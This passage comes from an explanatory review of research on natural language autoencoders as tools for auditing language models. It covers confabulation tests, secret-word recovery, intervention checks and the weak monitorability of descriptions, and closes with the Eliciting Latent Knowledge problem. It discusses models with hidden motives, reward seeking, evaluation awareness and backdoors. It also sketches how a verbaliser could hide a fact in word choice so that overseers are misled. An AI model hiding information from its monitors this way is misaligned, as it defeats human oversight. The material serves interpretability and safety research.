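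They then trained a target model on biographies of people they had invented. The verbaliser had never seen these biographies, so it could answer correctly only by guessing or by getting the information from the target's activations. The table shows how often each method named the right country of origin.

| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country fits the person's name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
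| Countries shuffled among the people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's score fell from 72% when the countries no longer matched the names. It had probably recovered the name from the activation and guessed the country from that. Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the verbaliser had information about invented people that the target lacked, so a faithful module should have had nothing to report. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably correct by chance.

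These experiments did not cover natural language autoencoders, which are trained differently, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the general point. Their verbaliser, a full language model, could infer things the activation does not contain. They suspect it does this less than a model that can read the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation. The objection also applies to the audit for a hidden motive, because the researchers built that verbaliser from the altered model, which had read about the fictitious Oxford study. When a description mentions reward-model bias, the idea might come from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory. This difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the altered model has learned, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the model added chocolate to a particular recipe.

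*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence that the activation matters. They used Anthropic's released modules for four open models and 20 altered versions of each model, each version trained to conceal a different secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and gave the difference to the verbaliser. The verbaliser had been built for the original model, so it could not have learned the secret word in training. It named the secret word for most of the altered versions.

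They also did arithmetic with activations, in the style of "king − man + woman = queen". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. These results would be hard to get from general knowledge alone. They show that the module can report which word or concept an activation contains, even in a situation it was not trained for, but not whether it can report what the model is doing with that concept.

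### Training that starts from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction rewarded true descriptions, a module that began with false ones should learn to produce true ones. Researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude to write warm-start texts in which every statement was false, then training the module in the usual way.

The resulting module had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a module with an ordinary warm start. But only 0.7% of its claims about the input were true, even after reinforcement learning had slightly raised that share. In the ordinary module, reinforcement learning had lowered the share from 21% to 7.6%.

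One explanation is that the false texts still contained a few useful facts. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it got everything else wrong, and the last word matters a lot for reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied systematically with the subject, like the swapped cats and dogs.

Training for reconstruction did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every warm-start text ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser stopped producing this demand within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, because words that are the same for every activation don't help tell activations apart. Training thus selects for text that distinguishes activations, whether or not it is true.

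These runs used a small model and less training data than Anthropic's. The far higher share of true claims for Opus 4.6 suggests that larger models may do better. But the Opus module also had a better warm start, and no one has yet repeated the experiment with false texts at that scale.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld (2026), gives a philosophical account of the same problem. In their hypothetical example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case replacing the second with a false explanation would not lower the score.

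They contrast this with testing by intervention. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that the feature helped determine which capital it gave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also performed interventions, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. In one, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, and about half the time the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

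In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affected the choice, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. The difference may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to predict what the model will do, but it matters to one who wants to know whether the model is pursuing a reward.

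They make a similar argument about evaluation awareness. A state that only registers artificial wording would also change when researchers make a test more realistic. They add that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means is least useful for hidden goals and deception, where there is usually no known truth to check the descriptions against.

They propose that developers test a sample of explanatory claims by intervention, report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and publish the error rate for claims that can be checked. In an audit, they would accept an explanatory claim only after it had passed an intervention test. These requirements are sensible, and the first shows that hidden goals can be checked to some extent. A researcher can edit a claim about a goal, change the activation to match, and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

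#### True and false accounts of one activation

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well a description separates true accounts from false ones, using the reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This favours the module, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and can compare its results with an activation that no human reader could interpret.

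The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of the time when compared with versions of itself that had one claim falsified, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the margin of error runs from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance.

In one conversation, the description referred to trademark compliance, and the false version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The table shows how much such edits increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, on average.

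| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstructor's output changed more when an account was reworded but stayed true than when it became false with nearly the same wording. This would be expected, because the training loss doesn't involve comparing two accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training.

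His test assumes that the original description is true, but verbalisers often confabulate, so some of the "true" claims were probably already false, and we learn nothing from changing one false claim to another. He also studied only one small model. Still, his result agrees with a check by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims one at a time. They found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to judge individual claims. Both results suggest that reconstruction favours true claims somewhat, but too weakly for an auditor to rely on.

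### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general form of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train a second component, the *reporter*, to give us that information.

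The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it whether the diamond is safe and reward the answers that people judge correct. Two different reporters would do equally well. One puts the AI's internal information about the diamond into words, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are fooled. Training on human approval therefore cannot distinguish between them, and may favour the second if people approve of wrong answers during training.

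Reconstruction training removes this particular incentive to tell people what they expect to hear, because no person scores the descriptions. Suppose a natural language autoencoder described the guard's activations, and the state for "diamond present" differed from the state for "diamond gone, camera fooled". If the verbaliser wrote "the diamond is safe" in both cases, the reconstructor could not distinguish them, and the verbaliser's score would fall.

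But the score might fall only slightly. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the diamond's presence could be a small part of an activation that also encodes the walls, the lighting and the time of day. The verbaliser could also mark the difference without stating it, for example by writing "a gleaming diamond" when it is present and "a shining diamond" when it has gone. The reconstructor would learn the distinction, but the owner would be reassured both times. The paraphrase tests suggest that codes like this carry little of the information in current descriptions, but the results are averages, and a code for one rare but important fact would hardly affect them.

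Human expectations can also return through the way descriptions are trained and selected. The warm-start texts are one language model's guesses about what another would be thinking, and a penalty keeps later descriptions close to their style. Researchers then decide which descriptions look insightful enough to follow up. In the Russian case, they could check the description against the training data. There may be no such record to check when a description of a model's motives merely sounds right.

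Some of a model's knowledge might never reach the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Other methods can detect the backdoor, but the model may be unable to put the trigger into words. They describe their audit of the altered Haiku model as eliciting latent knowledge, which is true in the sense that the descriptions revealed something the model had learned to conceal. But the researchers had planted that knowledge, so they could check the auditor's answer. Denamganaï likewise had to restrict his test to claims that could be checked against the conversation. Neither experiment tests the situation in the vault, where the owner has only the camera picture and the reporter's answers.
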